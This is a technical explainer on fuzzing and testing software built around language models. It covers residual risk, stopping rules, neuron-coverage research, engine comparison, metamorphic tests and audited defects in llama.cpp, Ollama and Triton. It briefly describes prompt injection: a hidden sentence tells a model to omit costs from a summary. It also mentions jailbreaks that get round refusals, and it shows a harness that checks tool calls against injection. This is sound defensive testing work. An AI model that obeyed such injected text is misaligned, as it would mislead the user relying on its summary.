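The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every input is drawn from the same probability distribution. AFL++ breaks this assumption whenever it adds an input to its queue. Suppose 50 paths have been seen once, and AFL++ then mutates the inputs behind 40 of them. Many of the mutants follow the same paths as their parents, so only 10 paths still have a single input. The estimate drops to a fifth of its former value even if the new runs give no information about undiscovered paths.

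Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz studied this bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). They found that the ordinary estimates of risk are far too low, and that a campaign might need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level. They proposed new estimators that account for the changing odds.

A tester without those estimators can use only the runs since AFL++ last found something new, because the queue has not changed since then and the odds have stayed roughly constant. If the last find was three hours ago at 4,000 runs a second, there have been 43.2 million runs since, and the limit is 3 ÷ 43,200,000, or about 1 in 14 million. At that rate, the next find would take about an hour on average. The tester should choose the length of the quiet period before fuzzing starts, because waiting until the fuzzer happens to go quiet gives a misleadingly low figure.

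### The rising cost of each further bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, analysed more than four processor years of campaigns on almost 300 programs. They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. But the number of machines needed to find more bugs in the same time grows exponentially, perhaps doubling with each new bug.

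A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has five defects, each ten times less likely to be triggered than the one before:

| Chance per run | Average time to find it at 4,000 runs a second |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 42 minutes |
| 1 in 100 million | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 days |
| 1 in 10 billion | 29 days |

Ten machines find the first three defects in a tenth of the time, but in any fixed period they find only about one more defect than a single machine does. Although real defects are not spaced so evenly, the testing time needed to find each new one still rises steeply whenever the frequencies of rare defects span many orders of magnitude.

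Later evidence supports this only indirectly. Shirai and colleagues cite an analysis that traced most bugs to recent changes. This is consistent with finding few new bugs in code that a service has fuzzed for years and easy ones in new code. The FFmpeg defect shows how long the rare bugs can last.

The result assumes the fuzzer stays the same. Comparison logging cut the 12-day search for the GGUF marker to a few runs, which no realistic number of extra machines would have done. Anthropic's Mythos model found the FFmpeg defect by reasoning about the code, in a campaign that cost about $10,000, according to VentureBeat. Once the curve flattens, a new harness, a new oracle or a careful reading of the code is usually a better use of money than more machines.

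### When to stop

SRLabs gives two rules for recognising a plateau. For an ordinary target, coverage has levelled off if the second half of the fuzzing time, such as the last 24 hours of a 48-hour run, brought no new coverage. Fuzzing a very large target can reveal an occasional new path for months, so coverage there counts as level if the last quarter of the time added less than 1%.

When coverage plateaus, the tester reads the coverage report, closes the gaps that matter, and restarts the fuzzer. SRLabs regards a campaign as finished when no important gap remains in the code that processes input, the tester has explained every other gap, and the fuzzer has run for a reasonable time since the last improvement without finding new coverage or crashes.

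The tester can check the harness against an old version with a known defect, and can also compare two or three runs that start from the same seeds. These runs should level off at similar coverage. If one reaches a part of the program that the others miss, none of them has reached its limit.

The tester should write the decision down, so that someone else can judge it later. For the summariser's reply parser, the record might look like this:

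```
Build:       AFL++ 4.40c, 8 instances, one with AddressSanitizer
Duration:    48 hours, 5.5 billion runs
Last find:   new edge at hour 19; 3.3 billion runs since then
Coverage:    91% of lines, 78% of branches in the parser
Not covered: failed memory allocations (accepted)
Not tested:  network client, replies over 1 MB
Check:       found the ENDBEGIN defect in the old version in 2 seconds
```

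### Fuzzing every change

A decision to stop fuzzing applies only to one version of the program, because later changes can add defects, as happened with the empty-tensor copy in llama.cpp's RPC server. The practical answer is to fuzz briefly on every change and for longer at night or at weekends.

On each change, the automated check first replays the whole stored corpus. With 5,000 inputs, this takes a second or two and catches most returning defects. The check then fuzzes for perhaps ten minutes, starting from the same corpus. At 4,000 runs a second, that is 2.4 million runs, which have a 21% chance of triggering a defect that appears once in 10 million runs on average. If the defect stays in the code, the checks on ten successive changes together have a 91% chance of catching it.

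Running every harness for ten minutes may take too long in a large project. syzbot, Google's service for fuzzing the Linux kernel, uses a language model to decide what to spend fuzzing time on. syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026) is a log of one such decision, about a patch that added a length check to a network file system's code for copying directory names. The model classified the patch as worth fuzzing and listed two functions to focus on and two kernel options to enable. A smaller project can instead use its coverage reports to run only the harnesses that execute the changed files.

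Comparing coverage before and after a change also reveals harnesses that have stopped working. `cov-analysis diff` lists lines that the corpus used to execute but no longer does. For example, if a developer adds a required setting to the model loader, the loading harness may start returning early. It will report no crashes, and only the lost coverage will show that it no longer tests the rest of the loader.

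### Comparing two fuzzing setups

A tester may want to know whether a dictionary or a different power schedule helps. One run of each setup can't answer this, because random mutations make the results vary. Suppose the tester runs a harness five times with a dictionary and five times without it, for the same length of time and from the same seeds:

| Setup | Edges reached in each run |
|---|---|
| With dictionary | 2,110, 2,140, 2,155, 2,190, 2,230 |
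| Without dictionary | 2,050, 2,090, 2,120, 2,135, 2,160 |

Someone who ran each setup once could have seen 2,230 against 2,050, a gain of 9%, or 2,110 against 2,160, a loss.

The Mann–Whitney U test, which *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* recommends, compares every run of one setup with every run of the other. Here the dictionary wins 20 of the 25 comparisons. If the dictionary made no difference, a result at least this uneven in either direction would still occur about 15% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance, so the tester needs more runs. The paper recommends 30 per setup, each lasting 24 hours, but that suits published research better than a choice between two dictionaries. Ten one-hour runs of each are practical for that choice, although short runs favour setups that start quickly.

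### Proof instead of testing

A fuzzer can show that a defect exists, but it can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. For example, there are more than 10^150,000,000 different 64 MB files. Formal verification instead proves a statement about all inputs, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step of the proof.

Machine-checked proofs used to take too much labor for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that they took about 3 person-years for the CompCert compiler and about 20 for the seL4 operating-system kernel.

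Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a much faster method of formal verification. With the verification company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, starting from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz. Each proof shows that a test's harness exits normally, without a memory error or failed assertion, on every input below a size limit.

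EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) puts the limit at 64 MB. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, which the checker Rocq verified, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. A proof attempt fails where the code has a defect, so the project also found bugs that years of testing had missed. Triggering one of them, in an image decoder, took about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, and fuzzers rarely try anything that large.

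A proof about a harness covers only the code that the harness calls. If llama.cpp's loading harness returns before parsing the file, as its coverage suggests, a proof about it would be valid but almost useless. The tester should therefore read a harness's coverage before anyone tries to prove something about it.

The proofs also depend on their model of the machine. Anthropic's proofs apply to single-threaded, statically linked programs for RISC-V processors in a simulated Linux environment, whereas most model servers use many threads and run on x86 or Arm processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a whole Linux process running an x86 program. None of these proofs covers scheduler defects like those GRIEF found, which involve many requests and threads, and often a GPU.

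Fuzzing is a good way to check the parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in the language Lean. The author removed the proofs and documentation and gave the code to a Claude agent with AFL++ and several memory checkers. Sixteen fuzzers made about 106 million runs in 19 hours and found no memory errors in the library's own code.

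They did find two defects outside the proofs. One was in the library's unverified ZIP archive parser. It tried to reserve as much memory as the file declared, without checking the size, so a 156-byte file could stop the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. It added 24 bytes to the requested size, and for sizes close to 2^64 the sum wrapped round to about 23, leaving the program with a tiny buffer for a huge read. The fixes are to compare the declared size with the file's length and to check the addition for overflow. llama.cpp's GGUF loader also lacked both checks.

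## What fuzzing does not show about a program that depends on a model

If a fuzzing campaign finds a defect, the tester can claim that a particular input makes a particular build fail, and anyone can check this by running the input again. A campaign that finds nothing shows only that no failure appeared with the seeds, build, oracle and running time used. An estimate of residual risk quantifies that result but doesn't make it apply more broadly.

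The oracle limits the claim more than testers often realise. The summariser's reply harness fails on memory errors and on escape bytes in the summary. This function would pass it:

```cpp
char *extract_summary(const char *reply) { return nullptr; }
```

AFL++ could fuzz a summarization program for a year, reach 100% line coverage and find no crashes, even though the program never returns a summary. AFL++ would miss this bug because the harness doesn't check that a valid model reply produces a summary.

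### Failures that look like normal runs

Several kinds of failure in a program that depends on a model leave nothing for an ordinary fuzzer to notice:

| Failure | Example in the summariser | What the fuzzer observes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The file reports a vote to repair a bridge, and the summary reports a vote to demolish it | Well-formed text |
| Harmful answer | The summary of a medicine leaflet gives ten times the correct dose | Well-formed text |
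| Prompt injection | A sentence hidden in the file tells the model to leave out the costs, and the model obeys | A slightly shorter summary |
| Faulty permission | The program overwrites another user's summary | A successful write |
| Logic error | The program returns the summary of the previous file | A normal exit |

A stub model can't produce its own wrong answers or follow an injected instruction, so testing for the first three failures requires a real model. Even with a real model, random byte edits rarely produce a sentence that changes the model's behaviour, and the program has no way to signal the change if they do.

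Adding a second model to judge the answers helps less than it seems to. Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million answers, it flags 90 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the answers it flags are harmful. Such a judge is more useful on a few hundred prompts that a person has chosen.

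Permission and logic errors can occur without a model. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz describe one in Ollama, which sends an access token when it downloads from a private registry. If the registry redirected the download to a different host, Ollama sent the token there too, when it should have dropped it. A test can detect this with two local servers, where the first redirects to the second and the second records any credentials it receives.

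They also found a command injection in NVIDIA's Triton server, which NVIDIA fixed in September 2025. Triton inserted the model's name, unchecked, into the shell command that started its Python backend. The shell could treat part of the name as a command, as it did with the backticks in Gemini CLI's commit message, so a client who chose the name could run other commands on the server. A sanitizer had no memory error to report because the shell ran a valid command. Most random names would cause an ordinary loading error, which is also the correct response to a bad name.

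The fix is again to avoid the shell, here by passing the name to the backend as a separate argument. A test build can also replace the function that starts programs, so that it only records the arguments. The harness then aborts unless the name arrives as one unchanged argument. Even a harmless name with a space in it would fail this check if the shell split it.

Bug reports suggest how common failures without a crash are. Over 35% of the inference-engine bugs that Liu and colleagues studied had other symptoms. The table breaks down all the bugs that appeared while an engine was starting up or serving a model:

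| Symptom | Bugs | Check that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 363 | Signal or uncaught exception |
| Unexpected output | 121 | Comparison with the original model, or a check on the text |
| Feature failure | 93 | Test of the documented result |
| Abnormal performance | 53 | Limit on time or memory |
| Hang | 30 | Time limit |
| Silent error | 4 | Review of the code |

AFL++ reports only crashes and hangs by default, so it could miss 271 (41%) of these 664 bugs even with inputs that trigger them. The true share of such bugs may be higher, because users notice a crash more easily than a slightly wrong answer.

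Some of the wrong outputs are easy to detect. Liu and colleagues sorted 102 cases in which the problem was the generated text itself into garbled characters (37), incoherent text (20), output that varied even with randomness switched off (17), abnormal length (15) and repetition (13). One DeepSpeed bug made the engine repeat the letter "e". A harness around a real model can check for garbling, length and repetition without knowing the right answer. These checks cover 65 of the 102 cases but miss fluent sentences that are false.

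### Why code coverage can't guide the search for wrong answers

Suppose a tiny model's last step turns two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, into a score for each possible answer. "Yes" scores 3*a* + *b*, and "no" scores *a* + 2*b*.

| Prompt | *a* | *b* | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | No |

Suppose a small model answers "yes" to one prompt and "no" to another, when both answers should be "yes". Both prompts run the same four multiplications and two additions to compute the scores. Only the comparison that picks the higher score can take a different branch, and that branch depends on which answer scores higher, not on whether the answer is right. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that many branches in such code depend on the size of the matrices, so different inputs often execute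 the same lines.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, measured this. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input reached 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the units in a network that each output one number. They therefore proposed neuron coverage, which counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one input in the test set *T*:

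NC(*T*) = (number of neurons with output above *t* for some input in *T*) ÷ (total number of neurons).

In their example, a picture of a red car activates 5 of 8 neurons, so coverage is 62.5%.

Their tool changes an input to raise neuron coverage and to make several models disagree about it. It starts with an input that all the models put in the same class *c*, picks one model *j* and one inactive neuron, and increases this quantity:

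(sum of the other models' probabilities for *c*) − λ₁ × (model *j*'s probability for *c*) + λ₂ × (the neuron's output).

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the goals. The tool calculates how each part of the input affects the total, then makes small changes in the direction that raises the total until model *j* disagrees with the others. In one case, a self-driving model steered left when given a picture of a road but right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker version.

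For each of 15 models, the tool found an input that caused a disagreement within one second, on average, on a laptop. Its inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than randomly picked ones. Raising coverage was one of the tool's goals, so the second result shows only that it met that goal. The tool identified errors by disagreement between models, so the experiment doesn't show that higher neuron coverage helps find them.

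Odena and Goodfellow objected that neuron coverage is too easy to satisfy, citing a finding that 25 random images activated nearly every neuron in a digit classifier. Their fuzzer stores a list of activations, *a*(*x*), for each input *x* in its corpus. It keeps a new input if

min ‖*a*(*x*) − *a*(*c*)‖ > *L*,

where the minimum is over the stored inputs *c* and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. If the nearest stored activations are (1, 2) and the new ones are (4, 6), the distance is 5. The fuzzer keeps the input if *L* is 3 and discards it if *L* is 6. The tester has to choose *L*, since a low value makes nearly everything new and a high one makes almost nothing new.

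"TensorFuzz: Debugging Neural Networks with Coverage-Guided Fuzzing" describes a test on a digit classifier that was 98% accurate. The researchers deliberately used a badly written formula so that numerical errors were possible. No image in the dataset caused one, but the fuzzer quickly found inputs that produced NaN ("not a number"). NaN is also an unambiguous failure, unlike a wrong answer.

### Experiments with neuron coverage

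Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising neuron coverage improves a test set. They used two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that cause a model to err. They added a term that rewards spreading activity over more neurons, then generated 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images for eight models. For 64 combinations of settings, they measured how neuron coverage correlated with three qualities of the test sets:

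| Quality | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs cause errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Images look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Predictions are spread evenly over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as the goal when generating tests, because that can make the tests worse, though they don't call the metric useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites similar earlier results. In one study, retraining models on inputs from a coverage-driven tool did not improve the models' quality in step with coverage, and the tool was less effective than a search that directly followed the model's gradients.

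Most of this work used image classifiers. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) reported a more favourable result for language models in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. Neuron coverage differed clearly between normal prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and a detector based on activations classified 93.61% of prompts correctly on average. This shows that activations can separate two known groups of prompts, but not that a fuzzer that raises coverage will find new errors. Storing the activations for 8,000 prompts also took 5.2 TB, or 650 MB per prompt.

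Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested the link between coverage and errors more directly on language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two sets of altered copies. Small changes in the first set, such as "Htow" for "How", left the model's answer the same, while similar changes in the second, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made it wrong. If coverage responds to errors, the second set should add much more coverage than the first.

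Error-causing changes to the inputs raised coverage hardly more than harmless ones did. Across 33 combinations of coverage measure and model type, the tabulated coverage values rose by 0.048 on average with the error-causing changes and 0.046 with the harmless ones. The paper's abstract puts the difference at 0.32%. The gap was sometimes larger. In models of the type that chatbots use, for example, neuron coverage with a high threshold rose by 0.041 with the error-causing changes and 0.019 with the harmless ones. With a low threshold, the original inputs had already activated essentially every neuron in BERT, so a fuzzer would have essentially no new neuron coverage to find.

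Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide input generation. The abstract reports 4.56% more adversarial examples and the introduction 3.35%. Measuring coverage would be hard to justify for either gain if it slows each run by more than a few per cent. The coverage measures were more useful for detecting variety. Test sets with more widely spread inputs scored higher in 26 of the 33 combinations, and sets with better balanced categories did so in 30.

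#### Newer measures

Neural coverage (NLC), a measure from 2023, is designed to avoid thresholds by calculating how much the neurons in each layer vary, separately and together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, a critical review by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), shows with a simple example that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with the values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the test set still contains the original inputs.

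NLC's developers suggested ignoring any input that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, which reduced the score by up to 10.42% in experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues add that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, since a few inputs that all cause errors may exercise very little of the model.

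Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, restrict coverage to the parts of a model's activity that relate to safety. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model and find the 64 directions in which its internal activations vary most. For a new prompt *x*, the strength of direction *j* is

*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*),

where *h*(*x*) is the list of activations in one layer, *μ* is its average over the 100 prompts and *v*ⱼ is the direction. The simplest of their six measures is the share of directions whose strength exceeds a threshold for at least one prompt.

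The new measures correct a fault of neuron coverage. Adding harmless prompts to a set of safety tests raised the older neuron-level measures by 21.56% on average, but the new ones by only 0.76%. On a second set, adding prompts that had got round the model's refusals raised the new measures by 17.89% and the older ones by 12.89%.

The method could help a tester remove redundant prompts from a large safety test set. But the main experiments used models with about seven billion parameters. The directions also come from the 100 prompts someone chose, so a kind of harm missing from those prompts may have no direction of its own. The measure describes the prompts, so someone still has to judge the model's answers.

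### Comparing two engines that run the same model

Two engines that load the same weights should give almost the same probabilities for the next token, so each can serve as an oracle for the other. A tester can compare them in three steps, and Liu and colleagues describe defects that each could reveal:

1. Compare the token numbers that each engine produces from the same text. llama.cpp once split words such as "china" into the wrong tokens.
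2. Give both engines the same tokens and compare their probabilities for the next one at every position. In vLLM, a mistake in the code that tells the model where each token stands in the text made the output differ from the original model's.
3. Give both engines the same output tokens and compare the final text. llama.cpp once displayed some Unicode characters correctly on the command line but not in server mode.

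The second step gives both engines the same tokens at every position, because otherwise they would soon be continuing different texts. Small differences are normal, so the tester needs a tolerance, as in the log-probability rule that Zhao and colleagues use. Both engines should also use the same number format, since rounding the weights to fewer bits changes the results.

A large difference between two engines shows that at least one is wrong but not which one. A third implementation, such as the model developer's original code, can help identify the faulty engine. If two engines share code, they can also share a defect. Tokarev and Itach list Ollama and LM Studio among the programs that use llama.cpp, so a test that compares either of them with llama.cpp may run the same faulty function twice.

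Agreement between engines doesn't show that an answer is true. If the model has learned a wrong date, both engines should produce it. Comparing different models, as Pei and colleagues did, can reveal such mistakes, but it works best when each model chooses from a short list of classes. Two chatbots can word correct answers differently, and they can also make the same mistake.

### Relations between inputs

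A tester who doesn't know the correct output may still be able to say how two outputs should relate. Metamorphic testing checks that relation, and *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes it as suited to programs for which exact expected outputs are unavailable. A related method, property-based testing, checks rules that should hold for every generated input.

For example, a program that receives a model's reply in pieces should extract the same text wherever the pieces begin and end. This harness checks that, with `Parser` standing for the program's own class:

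```cpp
extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size < 2) return 0;
    const uint8_t *reply = data + 1;
    size_t length = size - 1;
    size_t cut = data[0] % (length + 1);      // first byte picks the cut

    Parser whole, parts;
    whole.feed(reply, length);
    parts.feed(reply, cut);
    parts.feed(reply + cut, length - cut);
    if (whole.text() != parts.text()) abort();
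    return 0;
}
```

The check needs no model and can run thousands of times a second. It turns a logic error that would silently lose a word into a crash that AFL++ can report. The check would still accept a parser that always returns an empty string, so the harness also needs a few replies with known correct results.

Other relations test the server or the model:

| Change | What should stay the same | What a difference may mean |
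|---|---|---|
| Reorder the fields in a JSON request | The settings the server uses | A later field wrongly overrides an earlier one |
| Send a request alone, then alongside others | The answer, apart from rounding effects | Requests affect one another |
| Add a sentence about the weather to an invoice | The total the model reports | Irrelevant text distracts the model |

The first two relations should always hold. The third describes the model's behaviour, so the tester has to measure how often it fails. If the reported total changes for 12 of 300 invoices after the edit, but for only 3 when the tester repeats the original request, the extra sentence probably causes some of the changes.

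A relation between two answers can hold even when both are wrong. If an invoice comes to 120 with tax and the model always leaves out the tax, it will report 100 with or without an added sentence about the weather. Some relations are also less certain than they seem. An added sentence may belong in a summary, so a changed summary isn't necessarily a defect.

### Rules for tool calls

Suppose the summariser gains a tool that emails the summary, and the model can call it. Two rules should hold whatever the model replies: the program sends mail only to addresses the user typed, and at most once per run. The tester can replace the function that sends mail with one that checks these rules:

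```python
class RuleBroken(Exception):
    pass

class MailRecorder:
    def __init__(self, user_addresses):
        self.allowed = set(user_addresses)
        self.sent = 0

    def send(self, to, body):          # replaces the real function
        self.sent += 1
        if to not in self.allowed:
            raise RuleBroken("address did not come from the user")
        if self.sent > 1:
            raise RuleBroken("more than one email in a run")
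```

The harness creates a new recorder for each run, and the stub model returns sequences of tool calls that the fuzzer generates. The check belongs at the end, where the program would act. If the model proposes a forbidden address, the program passes the test by refusing it.

Replacing the model with a stub gives a useful test for prompt injection. A fuzzer is bad at writing text that misleads a model, but it doesn't have to, because the stub can directly return the call that a misled model would make. If the program refuses the call, the wording of the injected text doesn't matter for that action.

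These rules can't show that the program did what the user wanted. For example, an injected sentence may make the model leave the costs out of a summary, which the program then sends once, to the right address. The rules also cover only the actions someone thought of. An action that doesn't go through the recorder, such as a web request containing the same text, needs its own rule.

A tester can check the rules by breaking the program on purpose, for instance by deleting its address check in a test copy. If the harness doesn't report the change within a few minutes, either the rule is wrong or the generated calls don't reach the changed code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites ACH, a system at Meta that automates a similar idea by inserting faults of a chosen kind into code and then generating tests that detect them.

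### Defects found by reading the code

Some defects cause memory errors that a sanitizer would catch, but a fuzzing campaign almost never creates the conditions that trigger them. Tokarev and Itach, researchers at the security company Cyera, found ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp by auditing three areas: the code that connects it to Android apps, the server's handling of requests while it loads and unloads a model, and the GGUF metadata parser. Fuzzers easily reach some of this code, such as the metadata parser, but not all of it.

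To find the use-after-free defects, they first worked out how the program creates, uses and frees an object in a single thread. They then drew the same steps for two threads side by side on a timeline and looked for a point where one thread could free the object while the other was still using it. Finally, they checked whether the real code allowed that order and wrote a test for it.

llama-server has a defect in which it unloads an idle model while a request is still using the model's vocabulary. The defect can occur only with the option `--sleep-idle-seconds`, so a harness that calls the request handler directly will probably never trigger it. Sending requests to the full server is slow too. Suppose the server sleeps after one idle second, a request is vulnerable for 50 microseconds and reloading the model takes two seconds. A request sent at a random moment in the idle second has a 1 in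 20,000 chance of overlapping with the unloading. At three seconds per attempt, the tester would need almost 17 hours on average to get one overlap.

The Android defect was in sample code that several apps had copied. The sample kept the model's working data in global variables, which all threads shared. If the user closed a chat while a background thread was running the model, the app could free data that the thread was still using. The code's lock did not cover the whole time the data was in use. The fix is to hold the same lock while using the data and while freeing it. A later version replaced the sample, but Tokarev and Itach consider the defect only partly fixed because the new code still shares unprotected global variables.

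Ventuzelo and Benazzouz found a heap buffer overflow in Ollama by fuzzing it with malformed model files. They also attacked Triton in a hacking contest and reported a command injection that NVIDIA already knew about. Before the contest, NVIDIA had four engineers audit Triton and a second product, and the engineers found more than 20 bugs.

These cases show what each method can find but not which finds more for the same money, because the teams examined different code for different lengths of time. The same is true of the FFmpeg defect that Anthropic's model found after years of fuzzing had missed it. A fair comparison would give fuzzers and AI auditors the same old release of a server and the same budget, then count the confirmed defects and false alarms from each. The release's later fixes should be known but absent from the AI auditor's training data, since it might otherwise have memorized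 them.
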